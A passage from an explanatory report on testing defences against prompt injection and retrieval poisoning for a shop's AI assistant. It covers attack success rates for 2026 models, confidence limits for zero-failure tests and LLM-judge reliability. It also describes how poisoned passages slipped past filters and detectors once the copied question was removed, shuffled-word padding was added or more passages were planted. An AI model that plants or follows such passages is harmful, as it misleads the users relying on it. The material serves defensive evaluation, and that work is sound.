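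A defence can also score well by making the agent ignore every instruction it reads, including useful ones such as the payment details on an invoice. *StepGuard* (2026) explains that AgentDyn includes both helpful and hostile third-party instructions.

### Results for models of 2026

Newer models resist planted instructions much better than GPT-4o did. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports that attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts, according to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The 15-attempt rate was 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

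TechFeed reports that the benchmark has 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios that cover coding, tool use and operating a computer's interface. Anthropic developed it with the security company Gray Swan and the British and American government institutes for AI testing. The outside partners' involvement makes the comparison more credible, but Anthropic helped build the test on which its own models did best. The shop's assistant would use its own tools and permissions, so its rate could be higher or lower.

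Attacks on browser agents failed in all 129 test scenarios in the same system card, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. This is encouraging, but it doesn't mean the true success rate of such attacks is zero.

### What a test with no failures can rule out

If each attack has a probability p of succeeding and n attempts are independent, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p for which this equals 5%:

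(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a system passes all 100 tests, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3%. A system that fails 3% of the time would still pass all 100 tests about once in 20 tries.

| Tests without a failure | Highest rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 129 | 2.3% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

These limits apply only to attacks like those in the test. They also assume the trials are independent, and 100 rewordings of one planted email aren't. If the assistant resists one, it will probably resist most of the others for the same reason.

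Small chances add up over repeated attempts, as in the EchoLeak example. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports a 1% ASR for an earlier version of Anthropic's browser agent and describes it as a meaningful risk. Over 100 independent attempts, the probability of at least one success would be

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

At 3%, the most that 100 clean tests leave plausible, it would be 95%.

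Real attempts aren't fully independent either. The next table compares measured rates with the rates expected if attempts were independent. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, which describes an earlier test by Gray Swan.

| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
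| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The measured rates are lower, probably because the average combines scenarios in which attacks nearly always fail with others in which they often succeed. Repeated attempts soon succeed where the model is already vulnerable but add little elsewhere. A company whose use resembles one of the vulnerable scenarios therefore faces a higher risk than the average, so the shop should report results separately for each type of request.

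### Attacks that give themselves away

Benchmark attacks can be easier to detect than real ones. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) examined 21 published evaluations of defences against poisoned passages. At least eight used passages that contained an exact copy of the target question, as PoisonedRAG's do. A filter can catch such passages by looking for the question, without examining the false claim.

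Kumar and Sahaym deleted the copied question from PoisonedRAG's passages and changed nothing else. The search still returned 93% of them, but the share the RAGuard filter missed rose from 19% to 76%.

They also found that 12 of the 21 evaluations didn't report how many clean passages the defence removed at the setting its developers would use. Some studies instead report how well a filter ranks passages, which can hide a complete failure. Suppose a filter removes any passage that scores above 0.5, and clean passages score 0.1 while planted ones score 0.9. If an attacker rewrites the planted passages so that they score 0.3, the filter still ranks them all as more suspicious than the clean ones but removes none of them.

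Kumar and Sahaym tested their own filter on planted medical passages padded with shuffled words to match the length of the clean ones. The filter still scored a planted passage higher than a clean one about 95% of the time, but it missed 98.6% of the planted passages. A threshold that removed 5% of clean passages would have reduced the share of planted passages missed to 32%. An attacker who took the defence into account got 97.7% of their passages through.

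The shop should therefore let its testers read the defence's documentation and revise their attacks, and it should report how many attempts they made. The testers should also vary the number of planted pages. Dahal and Xiong tested a detector that looks for unusual gaps between retrieval scores. With one planted passage per question, it caught 59 of 60 successful attacks on HotpotQA. With five, it caught none of 96, probably because the planted passages filled the results and all scored about equally high.

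Most tests also give the attacker the exact questions in advance. Of the 64 attack studies in the survey by Xu and colleagues, 31 cover attacks on future questions that the attacker doesn't know, or attacks that use repeated queries to extract whatever records they can. Only one of the 15 evaluation studies focuses on such attacks. The shop can have one person write the forged pages and another, who hasn't seen them, collect the questions from real customers' messages.

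### How reliable are automatic judges?

Researchers often have a language model judge the replies because people can't read thousands of them. Korn's judge usually matched human labels, but it was much less reliable for one important category, correct answers that also pointed out the contradiction between sources. Human labels confirmed only about 48.5% of the replies it put in that category. Ahmed and colleagues report that their judge, which sorted replies into current, outdated and unclear answers, matched human labels for 92.5% of 200 replies.

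These two percentages measure different things, and one judge could achieve both. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 replies really point out a contradiction. The judge finds all 50 but wrongly adds 53 others, and makes no other mistakes:

precision = 50 ÷ (50 + 53) ≈ 48.5%

accuracy = (1,000 − 53) ÷ 1,000 = 94.7%

A developer who saw only the judge's accuracy might trust its count of 103 replies, which is about twice the true number. Testers therefore need to check a judge separately for each category they plan to report, with enough human-labeled examples of the rare ones.

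Even a judge with 92.5% accuracy may not be accurate enough to detect a small improvement. The ranking formula that Ahmed and colleagues tested lowered the rate of lost answers by as little as 4.6 percentage points, which is less than the judge's 7.5% error rate. Many of the judge's errors cancel out if it makes the same mistakes with and without the formula, but they may not if one condition produces more vague replies.

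Human labels aren't perfect either. The two people who labelled the replies for Ahmed and colleagues initially agreed on only 76% of them, and a third person settled the other 48 replies. Some replies are hard to classify, such as one that gives the current advice and then hedges.

The shop can avoid much of this uncertainty by asking questions with short, fixed answers. Software can check whether a reply contains "37 days" and send a person only those replies that also mention 14 or 90. It can detect leaked markers and unwanted refunds without reading the assistant's explanation.
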